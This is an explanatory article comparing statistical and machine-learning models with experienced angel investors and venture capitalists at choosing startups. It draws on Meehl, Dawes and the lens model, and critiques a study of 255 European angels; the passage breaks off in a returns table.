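# Statistical models versus experienced investors in choosing startups

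## What are investors and models being asked to predict?

Early-stage investing means buying shares in young companies, often before they have a finished product or steady sales. Business angels and venture capitalists do much of it. A business angel, or angel, is a private person who invests their own money. A venture capitalist (VC) is a professional who raises a fund from others, such as pension funds and wealthy families, and invests it. Both find it hard to choose because the companies have little or no record to study and a few successes produce most of the returns.

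Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared experts' forecasts with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. A study of 255 European angel investors reported an exception, in which experienced angels with little measured bias earned more than a machine-learning algorithm. The strength of that evidence depends on what the angels and the algorithm each had to predict and how the researchers measured their performance.

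### From proposals to investments

Angels tend to invest in startups before VCs do. The OECD's *Financing high-growth firms* (2011) ranks angels as the most important source of outside share capital for seed and early-stage companies, with typical investments of $25,000 to $500,000, and places most VCs at later stages. In Britain, angels often invest less. Those who answered a survey in early 2025 for the British Business Bank's *Small Business Equity Tracker 2025* (2025) reported a median first investment of £15,000 in the 2023/24 tax year, though a few large sums raised the mean to £50,000. The median angel made two investments that year, and a quarter made none.

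VCs see far more companies than they fund. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 VCs at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016 for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* Their questions included how many startups reached each stage for every deal that closed.

| Stage | Startups per closed deal |
|---|---|
| Considered | 101 |
| Met the management | 28 |
| Reviewed with the partners | 10 |
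| Due diligence | 4.8 |
| Term sheet offered | 1.7 |
| Deal closed | 1 |

Due diligence is the formal investigation, which includes calls to references (ten on average) and a study of the industry and its rivals. A term sheet sets out the conditions of an offer. The average deal took 83 days to close and 118 hours of due diligence, but almost none of that effort goes to the startups that drop out early. About 73 of the 101 drop out before anyone at the firm has met the founders. Most rejections are therefore based on a document or an introduction, which is roughly what a model would have to work with.

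British selection rates look similar or lower. According to *The early stage equity finance journey of potential high growth companies*, a report from the UK Department for Business and Trade, typical VC managers take about 10% of applications to a meeting and fund fewer than 2%. One manager described receiving perhaps 5,000 applications a year for 8 to 12 investments, with 99% of the investments coming through people the firm already knew. Among the VCs surveyed by Gompers and colleagues, only 10% of deals began with an approach from the company's own management. Investors therefore judge an already selected group of startups, which differs from the group a model evaluates when it scores a whole database.

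In the same survey, 95% of VC firms named the founding team as important in choosing investments, and 47% named it as the most important factor. Business model (83%), product (74%) and market (68%) came next, and 56% mentioned the price. In 2025, British angels also put the team's skills and experience first, followed by commercial traction, meaning evidence of sales or users. Much of the judging is informal. Of the VC firms, 44% said they often make gut decisions, 9% used no financial metrics, and only 11% analysed their own past investments quantitatively.

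These answers are self-reported, and the sample probably makes VCs look better than they are. Response rates were highest among alumni of elite business schools and of a selective fellowship, and the median respondent placed their previous fund in the top quarter of the industry. The factor an investor names as decisive also may not be the one that determines the decision.

### How a model arrives at a score

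A statistical model is any fixed rule that turns facts about a startup into a score. A checklist that gives one point for each founder who has run a company before is a model. In machine learning, researchers give a computer training data, which are facts about past startups and their results, and the computer searches for the rule that best reproduces those results. The researchers then apply the rule to test data, which come from startups that were not used in the search. Only the rule's accuracy on the test data is evidence that it can predict.

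Jafari, Mobini Dehkordi and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball*, reviewed 57 studies that used machine learning to predict how startups would fare, and found that 72% of them used methods based on decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by yes/no questions and gives every case in the same branch the same prediction. Gradient-boosted trees add up the predictions of many small trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. XGBoost is one popular implementation.

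In a simple example, a model uses two decision trees to predict the third-year revenue of four invented startups. Its starting guess for each is their average revenue, £500,000.

| Startup | Founder has started a company before | Paying customers | True revenue | Guess after tree 1 | Error left | Guess after tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1,000 | 800 | +200 | 1,000 |
| B | yes | no | 600 | 800 | −200 | 600 |
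| C | no | yes | 400 | 200 | +200 | 400 |
| D | no | no | 0 | 200 | −200 | 0 |

Each tree can split the startups once, using one feature. If the first tree splits on founder experience, every guess ends up 200 away from the truth; if it splits on paying customers, every guess ends up 300 away, so it uses founder experience. Startups with experienced founders average 800, so the tree adds 300 to the guesses for A and B and subtracts 300 from those for C and D. The second tree predicts the remaining errors exactly by splitting on customers, adding 200 for startups with paying customers and subtracting 200 for those without.

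Real implementations allow several questions per tree, add only a fraction of each correction and may use hundreds of trees. With enough trees, a model can memorise almost any training set, including outcomes that were due to luck, so the perfect fit in the table doesn't show that the model can predict new cases. Test data are used to detect this memorisation.

### Returns, and counting hits

Investors usually state a return as a multiple or an internal rate of return (IRR). The multiple is the money returned, or the investment's current value, divided by the money invested. The IRR is the yearly growth rate that would turn the amount invested into the investment's later value.

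If an angel pays £20,000 for shares and sells them five years later for £60,000, the multiple is 3 and the IRR is (60,000 / 20,000)^(1/5) − 1, or 24.6% a year. If the sale had taken ten years, the multiple would still be 3 but the IRR would be 11.6%. With several payments in and out, the IRR is the rate r at which the sum of C_t / (1 + r)^t is zero, where C_t is the cash flow in year t, negative when the angel pays. While the angel still holds the shares, both figures depend on an estimate of what the shares would sell for.

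In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 63% of VC firms used the multiple to judge a deal and 42% used the IRR. Those that set a target required an average multiple of 5.5 or an average IRR of 31%, which makes sense only if many of the investments will fall far short.

Most models make a simpler prediction, success or no success, and can be scored by counting. For example, a model might pick 50 of 1,000 hypothetical startups.

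| | Succeeded | Did not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picked | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Model refused | 12 | 938 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all startups that succeed, before any selection. If 20 of 1,000 startups succeed, the base rate is 2%. If a model picks 50 of those startups and 8 succeed, its precision, the share of its picks that succeed, is 16%. Its recall, the share of all successes that it picked, is 8 in 20, or 40%. Accuracy is close to useless, because this model is right about 946 startups and a rule that rejects every startup is right about 980.

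Precision also depends on the base rate, even when the model's skill stays the same. If the model picks from a dataset in which 90 of 1,000 startups succeed, and it still picks 40% of the successes and 4.3% of the failures, it will pick 36 successes and 39 failures. Its precision is then 48%, three times as high as before.

*VCBench* (2025) tests how well language models (the systems behind chatbots) pick successful founders. In its dataset 9% of founders succeed, against 1.9% in the real world, and the paper advises caution in carrying the results over. It ranks models by the F0.5 score, which weights precision twice as heavily as recall. That suits an investor who can make only a few investments and loses money on the bad ones. For the human benchmark, it scales precision up in proportion to the base rate. In the invented example, this would turn a precision of 16% into 72%, when the same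 judge would really reach 48%, so if anything the adjustment favours the humans.

### What counts as success

The discussion above took for granted which startups succeeded, but researchers decide this in different ways. The counts below come from the review by Jafari and colleagues.

| Measure of success | Studies, of 57 | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, stock-market flotation or company status | 19 | A sale may be a rescue |
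| A later funding round | 13 | A company can raise money and still fail |
| Survival | 6 | A company can survive and return nothing |
| Valuation or investors' return | 4 | A valuation may exist only on paper |

Other studies in the review predict outcomes such as the result of a crowdfunding campaign or the avoidance of bankruptcy. Revenue is another possible target, though many young companies have none yet. Only 4 of the 57 studies tried to predict valuation or return, which is what investors are seeking.

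The measures can rank the same startups in opposite orders. Suppose an angel puts £20,000 into each of two companies, Alder and Birch. Alder raises £5 million from VCs eighteen months later, spends it too fast, and accepts a low offer from a buyer in year five. The VCs hold a liquidation preference, a right to be repaid before other shareholders, so the angel gets only £8,000 back. Birch never raises another round, but it makes a modest profit, and in year five a competitor buys it at a price that brings the angel £100,000. A study that measures success by later funding rounds would count Alder as a success and Birch as a failure. Measured by return, Birch does better, with a multiple of 5 and an IRR of 38%, compared with a multiple of 0.4 and an IRR of about −17% for Alder. A study of sales and flotations would count both as successes.

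The sale of a startup is an unreliable sign of success. In a survey by Gompers and colleagues, VC firms reported that 15% of their exits were flotations, 53% were sales or mergers and 32% were failures. But several VCs said that many of their sales were failures in disguise, and 24% of outcomes lost money. A model that predicts which startups will find a buyer is therefore partly predicting these failures.

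### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the investors and the model must judge the same startups, with the same information, on the same date, by the same measure of success. The researchers also need to know what happened to the startups that the investors or the model rejected.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked people and language models to make forecasts about projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Both got the same summary of about 500 words, which left out the venture's name and the sum raised so far. Nobody could know the results, and every project would have one whether or not a forecaster had liked it. But this is a less realistic test of investing, because forecasters couldn't meet the founders or call references, and a crowdfunding total is very different from a return on shares.

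Many studies are weakest in how they handle the date of decision, because their data contains leakage. Leakage is information that was not available when the prediction had to be made. Suppose a researcher in 2025 wants a model that could have picked the winners among the startups of 2015, and uses total funding from a company database as one of the model's inputs. That total includes money raised after 2015, much of it because the startup was doing well. The model will appear very accurate, even though no investor could have used it in 2015.

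Funding history is the most common input in the 57 studies that Jafari and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 39. Only a minority of the 57 guard against leakage by strictly separating earlier from later data. Funding from before the decision date is fair to use, but a high score needs checking. Some risk can remain even in careful work. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which evaluates startups with several language-model agents, used a single copy of the Crunchbase company database from January 2022. The paper acknowledges a remaining risk of leakage but describes it as small, because the fields are mostly static and contain nothing on future funding rounds. Language models add another risk, since their training text may include a company's later history.

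Results are harder still to get for the startups that investors refused. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant will miss the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Suppose an angel sees 1,000 startups and funds 20, and a model would have funded a different 20, with 5 in common. Returns are known for all 20 of the angel's picks but only 5 of the model's. Even those 5 are a poor guide to the model's other 15 picks, because the angel chose them partly on information the model didn't have, such as how the founder handled questions.

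Public databases often record whether a refused startup survived or raised money elsewhere, but they can't show what price the angel would have paid or how much the angel's help would have changed the outcome. VCs in the survey by Gompers and colleagues reported giving strategic guidance to 87% of their companies and introducing 69% to customers. If such help works, a refused startup's later failure is weak evidence that the angel was right to refuse it.

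## When do statistical models beat experts in other fields?

Researchers can compare models with experts more easily at parole boards, hospitals and universities than in investing. These institutions handle many similar cases, the results usually arrive within a few years, and researchers can give a model the same file that the expert read. Such studies date back to the 1920s. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and later researchers have mostly framed the comparison as he did.

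### Meehl's contest

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the terms Meehl set for comparing models with experts. Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole, and left open-ended questions to the experts. Both sides get the same information, which can include interviews and life histories, and are judged on their average accuracy across all the cases. They differ only in how they combine the information. The model applies a fixed procedure drawn from past results, while the expert, or clinician, weighs the facts informally. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count discussion among colleagues as part of the clinical method, which would include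 a partners' meeting at a VC firm.

The earliest study that Meehl found used a checklist. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men on parole in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had held a job, and gave one point for each favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the checklist with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When forecasting that a man would keep to his parole, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the checklist was right 86% of the time. When forecasting a violation, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the checklist was right 51% of the time. The checklist did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of forecast, and it made a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists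 could answer "uncertain".

Some psychologists objected to using group statistics to predict what an individual will do. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because the particulars of that person's life will determine whether they do. When doctors raised similar objections, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill replied that they also choose treatments by what happened to earlier patients. If the uniqueness of each patient makes statistics useless, it makes a doctor's experience useless too. The same reply applies to an investor who calls every startup unique but claims to have learned from thirty years of investing.

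### Seventy years of counting

Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, and the models were more accurate than clinicians in almost all of them. The models did better even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had, as Kahneman and Klein note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is now the standard count. It covers 136 studies that compared statistical models with experts on questions of human health and behaviour, including college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts, but leaves out subjects such as horse races and the weather. Models were clearly better in 63 studies, about equal to experts in 65, and clearly worse in 8, where "clearly" means a gap of roughly five percentage points in accuracy. On average, the models were about 10% more accurate. Recht also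 reports a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which 52% of 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

Experts did as well as models in nearly half of Grove's studies. In practice, a tie is a reason to use the model, which costs less per case, but the ties also show that the model's usual advantage is modest. None of these studies was about choosing companies.

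The older evidence also has weaknesses. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews on forecasting crime and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and that 89% had serious methodological flaws. Many used a stand-in for expert judgement, such as a court's decision, which may rest on more than a forecast. For a cleaner test, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that compared scoring tools directly with expert judgement. The 31 studies included 45,673 judgements of whether someone would offend. The tools were more accurate for violent, sexual and general offending, even after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias in the studies.

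Machine learning has not clearly widened the lead of statistical models over experts in these fields. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians predicted whether each of about 130 patients would stop injuring themselves. They were right 63% of the time, and a model that combined many decision trees was right 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a systematic review, machine-learning models were no better than traditional risk scales, although most studies were of poor quality.

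### Why crude formulas work

Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a model can keep most of its advantage without finding the best weight for each fact. He took facts that experts considered relevant, put them on a common scale, and added them up. The scale measures each fact's distance from the average in units of its typical spread, so that a test score and a grade average can be added together. The researcher also has to know whether a higher value of each fact is good or bad.

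One of Dawes's cases was admission to the graduate psychology programme at the University of Oregon, where teachers had rated 111 students some years after they entered. Dawes measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when forecasts have no linear relation to results and 1 when the two line up perfectly. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the teachers' ratings. A formula with fitted weights for test score, grades and the quality of the student's college reached 0.38, and the same three facts with equal weights reached 0.48. The committee's figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the students and because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done (the selective-labels problem).

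Dawes compared this case with others. The table below gives correlations with the actual outcome for the four cases that used real people. The "model of the judge" is a formula that imitates the expert, and "random weights" are weights chosen at random, except that each has the right direction.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
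|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. Fitted weights beat equal weights only in the first row, which had by far the most cases. With few cases, a fitted formula picks up chance patterns, and Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases for each fact to do better than equal ones. Anyone fitting a model to startup successes has the same problem, because successes are rare.

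Weights matter so little because even very different ones rank cases in much the same order. Suppose a startup's prospects depend on two unrelated factors, founder experience and sales, and sales deserve twice the weight. An investor who instead gives founder experience twice the weight will still produce scores that correlate 0.80 with the correct ones. Weighting the two equally raises the correlation to 0.95.

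The second column of numbers in the table is for models of the judges themselves. A researcher builds such a model by collecting a judge's forecasts for many cases and fitting a formula that predicts those forecasts from the facts. The formula uses no information about the actual outcomes, yet it usually forecasts them better than the judge does. In the study of neurosis and psychosis, this was true for 26 of 29 clinicians. The usual explanation is that judges apply a reasonable policy inconsistently. Tiredness, the previous case or an irrelevant detail shifts their verdicts, while the formula applies the same policy every time. But formulas with random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, so the judges' particular weights added little. The experts contributed the choice of facts and the knowledge of which way each one should move the forecast.

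Dawes gave a medical example of the same division of labour. Doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

Of Dawes's examples, the closest to investing is a 1976 study by Libby. Forty-three loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the firms, and models built to imitate each officer's judgments were right about 72%. This was the only published exception Dawes knew of to the pattern of such models beating the people they imitate. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then adjusted for a few extreme values in the ratios, and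 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better. Startups are harder to judge, because few have accounts worth analysing and few succeed.

### The lens model

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, splits a judge's accuracy into parts. Suppose an angel has rated 200 startups from 1 to 10 and the returns are now known. A researcher fits one model that predicts the returns from the recorded facts, and a second that predicts the angel's ratings from the same facts. The second is the model of the judge. Each leaves some error. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that links them:

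accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy is the correlation between the angel's ratings and the returns. The other terms are correlations too.

| Term | Correlation between | Example of a low value |
|---|---|---|
| G, agreement with the best model | The predictions of the two models | The angel overweights a founder's charm |
| Re, predictability | The best model's predictions and the returns | The recorded facts are poor clues to success |
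| Rs, consistency | The model of the judge and the angel's actual ratings | Similar startups get different ratings on different days |
| C, valid knowledge outside the model | The errors of the two models | The angel's departures from their usual policy are unrelated to the returns |

Bias is error that leans the same way each time. It lowers G when it leads an expert to overweight a feature, giving it more influence than its predictive power warrants. Noise, the unwanted scatter in judgments, lowers Rs. A bias that shifts every rating by the same amount doesn't affect the equation. If an angel rates every startup two points too high, their order and the correlation stay the same, though the angel may pay too much for all of them.

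If an angel investor has a G of 0.9 and an Rs of 0.7 in a field where Re is 0.5, and knows nothing useful beyond the recorded facts (so C is 0), the investor's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315. The best model's accuracy is Re, or 0.5.

| Judge | G | Rs | C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.315 |
| Bias removed | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Noise removed | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
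| Bias and noise removed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bias removed, outside knowledge added | 1 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The model of the judge, in the third row, beats the judge because it has the same bias but no noise. Its accuracy is G × Re, while the judge's is G × Re multiplied by an Rs below 1. In the fourth row, an angel with neither bias nor noise only ties with the best model, so self-discipline cannot make an angel more accurate than that model.

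To beat the model, the angel needs C above zero. With G at 1 and Rs at 0.7, the second half of the equation must add the missing 0.15. Since √0.75 × √0.51 is about 0.62, C must exceed 0.15 / 0.62, or about 0.24. If the bias remains and G is still 0.9, C must exceed 0.30. Low bias alone therefore cannot explain how some of the 255 European angels outperformed a well-fitted model.

A real model is less accurate than the best one, however, because its accuracy drops on new cases. For the Oregon teachers' ratings, the optimal formula reached 0.54 on the students it was fitted to, while fitted weights reached 0.38 on other students. A careful judge could beat a model like that without any outside knowledge.

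Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens-model results from 78 papers, covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the models of the judges averaged 0.64. G averaged 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C 0.05. On these figures, bias and noise reduce judges' accuracy by about the same amount, whereas in the worked example noise reduces it nearly four times as much as bias does. G was lower, at 0.71, in tasks with more than three clues, and an investor has dozens of clues.

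C was also higher when judges had to find the clues themselves, averaging 0.13, against 0.03 when experimenters supplied them. That favours investors, who meet founders and call references, although 0.13 is still well below the 0.24 that the angel in the example would need. A better model could also capture some of what C measures. Karelaia and Hogarth's models are linear, meaning they add up weighted facts, so a judge who notices that founder experience matters only in some industries would have a higher C. Gradient-boosted trees could learn that pattern from the same data, given enough cases.

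In the self-injury trial, the researchers added the clinicians' forecasts to the model to test for such knowledge. Accuracy fell from 67% to 65%, so the clinicians seem to have known little that wasn't already in the model, though about 130 patients are too few to rule out a small contribution.

### What an expert might know

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of valid information that a model lacks. A table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday. If he has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows about the injury will drop the forecast to almost zero, but the table has no entry for it. Similarly, an angel investor might learn from a former employer that a founder once falsified sales figures. That fact would outweigh everything in a startup database, and no such database would include it.

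Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but he wanted their exceptions scored like any other forecast. This matters because hunches are more common than broken legs. Suppose that over 500 Fridays the table is right 450 times. A friend who overrules it once, for the broken leg, is right 451 times. If the friend also overrules it on 50 other Fridays, on hunches that are no better than chance, the friend is right on 5 of them instead of the table's 45, and the total falls to 411. Overruling a yes-or-no forecast improves accuracy only if the exceptions are right more than half the time.

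Recht thinks that scoring by averages guarantees that the statistical rule will win. Imagine 100 startups whose recorded facts are identical, of which 10 will succeed. The most accurate policy based on those facts is to forecast failure for all of them, which is right 90 times. An expert who picks 10 by feel will on average find one success and be right 82 times. When the expert and the rule have the same facts and are scored by averages, the expert cannot beat the best fixed rule. Recht's objection is strong for a patient or a prisoner, who cares about one outcome rather than an average. It is weaker for an investor, whose return is the total over many bets. But that total is measured in money, and the 90 correct forecasts of failure in this example would earn nothing.

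The other argument for experts is that they recognise patterns they can't describe. Gary Klein, who co-wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, studied commanders of firefighting crews who had to act within moments. They rarely compared options. A commander would think of one plausible action, picture how it would play out, and then use it, adjust it or move on to the next. More than a decade of fires had taught them what usually comes next. Nurses in a unit for newborn babies could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers drew out the signs they were using. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A model that used only the textbook signs would have lacked this knowledge, so these nurses had the sort of C that the equation requires.

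### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, the other author, had the opposite experience. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he had come to know each one. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he knew the candidates. He and Klein tried to explain why the nurses were right and the interviewers weren't, and they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

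Reliable expert intuition depends on two conditions. First, the environment must contain regular clues to what will happen, though the clues don't have to be certain. Poker qualifies because good bets pay off over many hands, even though any one of them can lose. Second, the judge must have had the chance to learn the clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is not a good sign that an intuition is right, since a wrong one feels much the same. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions appears only under conditions that researchers can specify.

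Startup investors get slow, sparse feedback on their choices. Returns take years to arrive, and the median British angel made two investments in a year, or 20 in a decade at that rate. If 2% of startups succeed, an angel who picks 20 at random has a one-in-three chance of at least one success, and could easily mistake that luck for skill. VCs look at far more startups, but they don't learn what they would have earned on those they refused.

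The feedback is also ambiguous, because experts can influence the outcomes they predict. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century doctor known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. Investors' advice and introductions can likewise help a startup succeed, so its success is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems.

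It is harder to say whether startups offer regular clues. Kahneman and Klein consider the future value of individual stocks close to unpredictable, because the market price already reflects any useful public information. Startup shares have no public market, and a few people settle their price in private, so a well-informed angel might know something the price doesn't reflect. But Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well commercially but bad at judging whether its shares are cheap. An angel could likewise recognise a good company and pay too much for it. Investors get fast feedback on some tasks, such as checking a founder's claims with customers, and could become skilled at those while remaining poor at forecasting returns.

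Kahneman and Klein's requirements for using a model include a good set of facts to feed in, a result that can be measured reliably, many similar cases, and conditions stable enough that the model doesn't go out of date. Personal lending meets these requirements, and models have largely replaced loan officers there. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe the opposite extreme, a field where the facts are hard to put into numbers and it is unclear which past events are comparable. Startups fall somewhere between the two. Databases hold many thousands of them, but researchers disagree about what counts as success, and the market that made a company valuable ten years ago may have disappeared.

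Kahneman and Klein expect models to beat people where clues are weak, because models detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. In the lens model, however, experts need less private knowledge to beat the best model when recorded facts predict little. If Re is 0.2 rather than 0.5, an angel with G of 1 and Rs of 0.7 needs C of only about 0.09, which is less than the average of 0.13 for judges who found their own clues. An angel can have that knowledge only if startups offer clues that the database lacks and the angel has had enough feedback to learn which of them matter.

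## Did experienced angels who curbed their biases beat the algorithm?

In *It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!* (online 2020, journal issue 2022), Blohm, Antretter and colleagues compared the returns of 255 business angels with those of a machine-learning algorithm that chose from the same deals. The algorithm earned more than the average angel. But experienced angels who scored low on three measures of bias earned about three times as much as the algorithm, and the researchers concluded that such angels remain the benchmark for machines to beat.

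According to the lens model, low bias alone can't explain such a lead. The angels may have had information that the algorithm lacked, or the algorithm may have been a poor one. The lead may also partly result from how the researchers measured bias, counted angels and valued shares that nobody had sold.

### One platform and 51 deals

The angels invested through one of the largest angel platforms in Europe. Its staff screen each proposal. If enough members are interested, an experienced angel called the deal leader negotiates for the group and usually joins the startup's board, while the others stay passive. On average, 17 angels shared a deal, and each invested about €9,500. Membership grew from 136 in 2013 to 472 in June 2018, when the study ended. Of those members, 255 had invested in at least three startups, the minimum the researchers counted as a portfolio.

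Of every 1,000 startups that apply to the platform, about 400 supply more information, 40 pitch live to the members, 12 go through due diligence and negotiation, and 3 receive money. The study covers 623 ventures that reached the live pitch. The angels funded 51 of them, and the researchers had share prices only for those.

Blohm and colleagues don't name the platform, but it is probably GoBeyond, an angel network headquartered in Switzerland that also uses deal leaders and revalues its companies twice a year. GoBeyond's *Angel Investing Strategies and Portfolio Returns* (2019) describes joint research with some of the same people at the University of St. Gallen. If so, GoBeyond's reports help to explain how the study calculated its returns.

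### How the algorithm picked its portfolios

Fifty-one startups are too few to train a machine-learning model, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict survival, which they could check for all 623 ventures. They assumed that startups likely to survive would also be good investments. They set the 51 aside as test data and trained the algorithm on the other 572.

A program visited each venture's website to check whether it had survived. A venture counted as dead if the page returned an error, was blank or announced a closure, and an internet archive supplied the date. About 19% of the 572 ventures had died. This method would also count a startup as dead if a buyer absorbed it and shut down its site, even if the investors had made a good profit.

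The algorithm used gradient-boosted trees and 42 facts about each venture, including the tone and number of its tweets in its first year, the founders' earlier jobs and degrees, its starting capital, its industry, and how often people searched Google for that industry when the founders started the company. In each of 2,500 rounds, the researchers drew 400 ventures at random from the 572, allowing repeats, and trained a model on them. They then ranked the 51 test ventures by predicted risk of dying. For each portfolio size from three to 15, they picked that many ventures, starting with the safest, and looked up the IRR on the angels' shares in those companies.

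The algorithm's ranking was only a little better than chance. The researchers scored it with the concordance index, which is the share of pairs the model ranked in the right order, counting only pairs in which at least one venture died. Random guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The algorithm scored 0.60, so it got six pairs in ten right. That score is uncertain because it depends on only about ten deaths, if the 51 funded ventures died at the same rate as the others.

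Earlier work by the same group reported higher figures. In *Predicting new venture survival*, Antretter, Blohm and colleagues (2019) used tweets to distinguish failed ventures from survivors in up to 76% of cases. *Predicting Startup Survival from Digital Traces* (2018) reported up to 91% accuracy for five-year survival. But it tested survival rates as low as 10%, where predicting that every venture would fail would be 90% accurate. A low survival rate doesn't inflate concordance as easily, so 0.60 is the better guide to the algorithm's skill.

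The most useful predictor was the amount of negative emotion in a venture's tweets, followed by its starting capital and whether it sold to consumers or to other businesses. The founders' management experience ranked ninth and their experience of running a company twenty-first, although VCs usually name the team as the most important factor. However, the algorithm measured experience crudely, by searching LinkedIn profiles for words such as "founder" and "director" and counting the months, and it couldn't distinguish a good director from a bad one.

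### Three stand-ins for bias

The researchers couldn't observe how the angels thought, so they inferred each bias from the portfolio.

| Bias | How the study measured it | Another reason for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Local bias, a preference for startups nearby | Share of investments in the angel's own country | The platform offers many startups from that country |
| Overconfidence, too much faith in one's own judgement | How far the angel's largest investment stands out from the rest | The angel has made many investments |
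| Loss aversion, a stronger response to losses than to gains | Average stage of the startups, from 1 (seed) to 4 (late) | The angel wants to sell sooner |

The local-bias score depends partly on where an angel lives, because 58% of the investments made on the platform were in Swiss companies. A Swiss angel who ignored nationality would still have a mostly local portfolio, while an American angel who preferred American startups would find few on the platform.

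A deeper problem with the overconfidence score is that it can miss how much an angel's largest investment exceeds the others. The researchers convert each investment to a z-score, the number of standard deviations (a measure of spread) it lies from that angel's average, and use the highest as the overconfidence score. An angel who invests €5,000, €5,000 and €50,000 scores 1.15, and so does one who invests €5,000, €5,000 and €5,100, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

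The highest possible score also rises with the number of investments, n. It is (n − 1) / √n, which is 1.15 for three investments and 2.85 for ten, so nobody with fewer than six can score above 2. The study counts 91% of the angels as overconfident because their largest investment was more than one standard deviation above their average, but a small portfolio with one slightly larger investment easily passes that mark.

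Experienced angels have more investments, so it is harder for them to get a low score. The study's averages suggest that only about a quarter of the experienced cases fell on the low side. Those angels spread their money evenly over many startups, which may well be sensible but isn't the same as judging their own knowledge correctly.

The measure of loss aversion is the least direct. An angel who buys into older startups may fear losses, but may also want shares that are easier to sell, or may understand only businesses that already have customers. The stage at which an angel buys also influences how quickly the shares gain value on paper, so the measure affects the result apart from any fear of losses.

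### The returns

Across all portfolio sizes, the algorithm's picks earned an average IRR of 7.26% a year and the angels' portfolios earned 2.56%. At those rates, €10,000 would grow in five years to about €14,200 with the algorithm and €11,300 with the average angel.

Experienced angels averaged 5.20% and inexperienced ones 0.31%, both below the algorithm. The researchers then split each group at the median, or middle value, of each bias score.

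| Average IRR, % a year | Experienced, low bias | Experienced, high bias | Inexperienced, low bias | Inexperienced, high bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local bias | 6.80 | 3.74 | 3.86 | −3.65 |
| Loss aversion | 14.41 | −1.34 | 0.81 | −0.45 |
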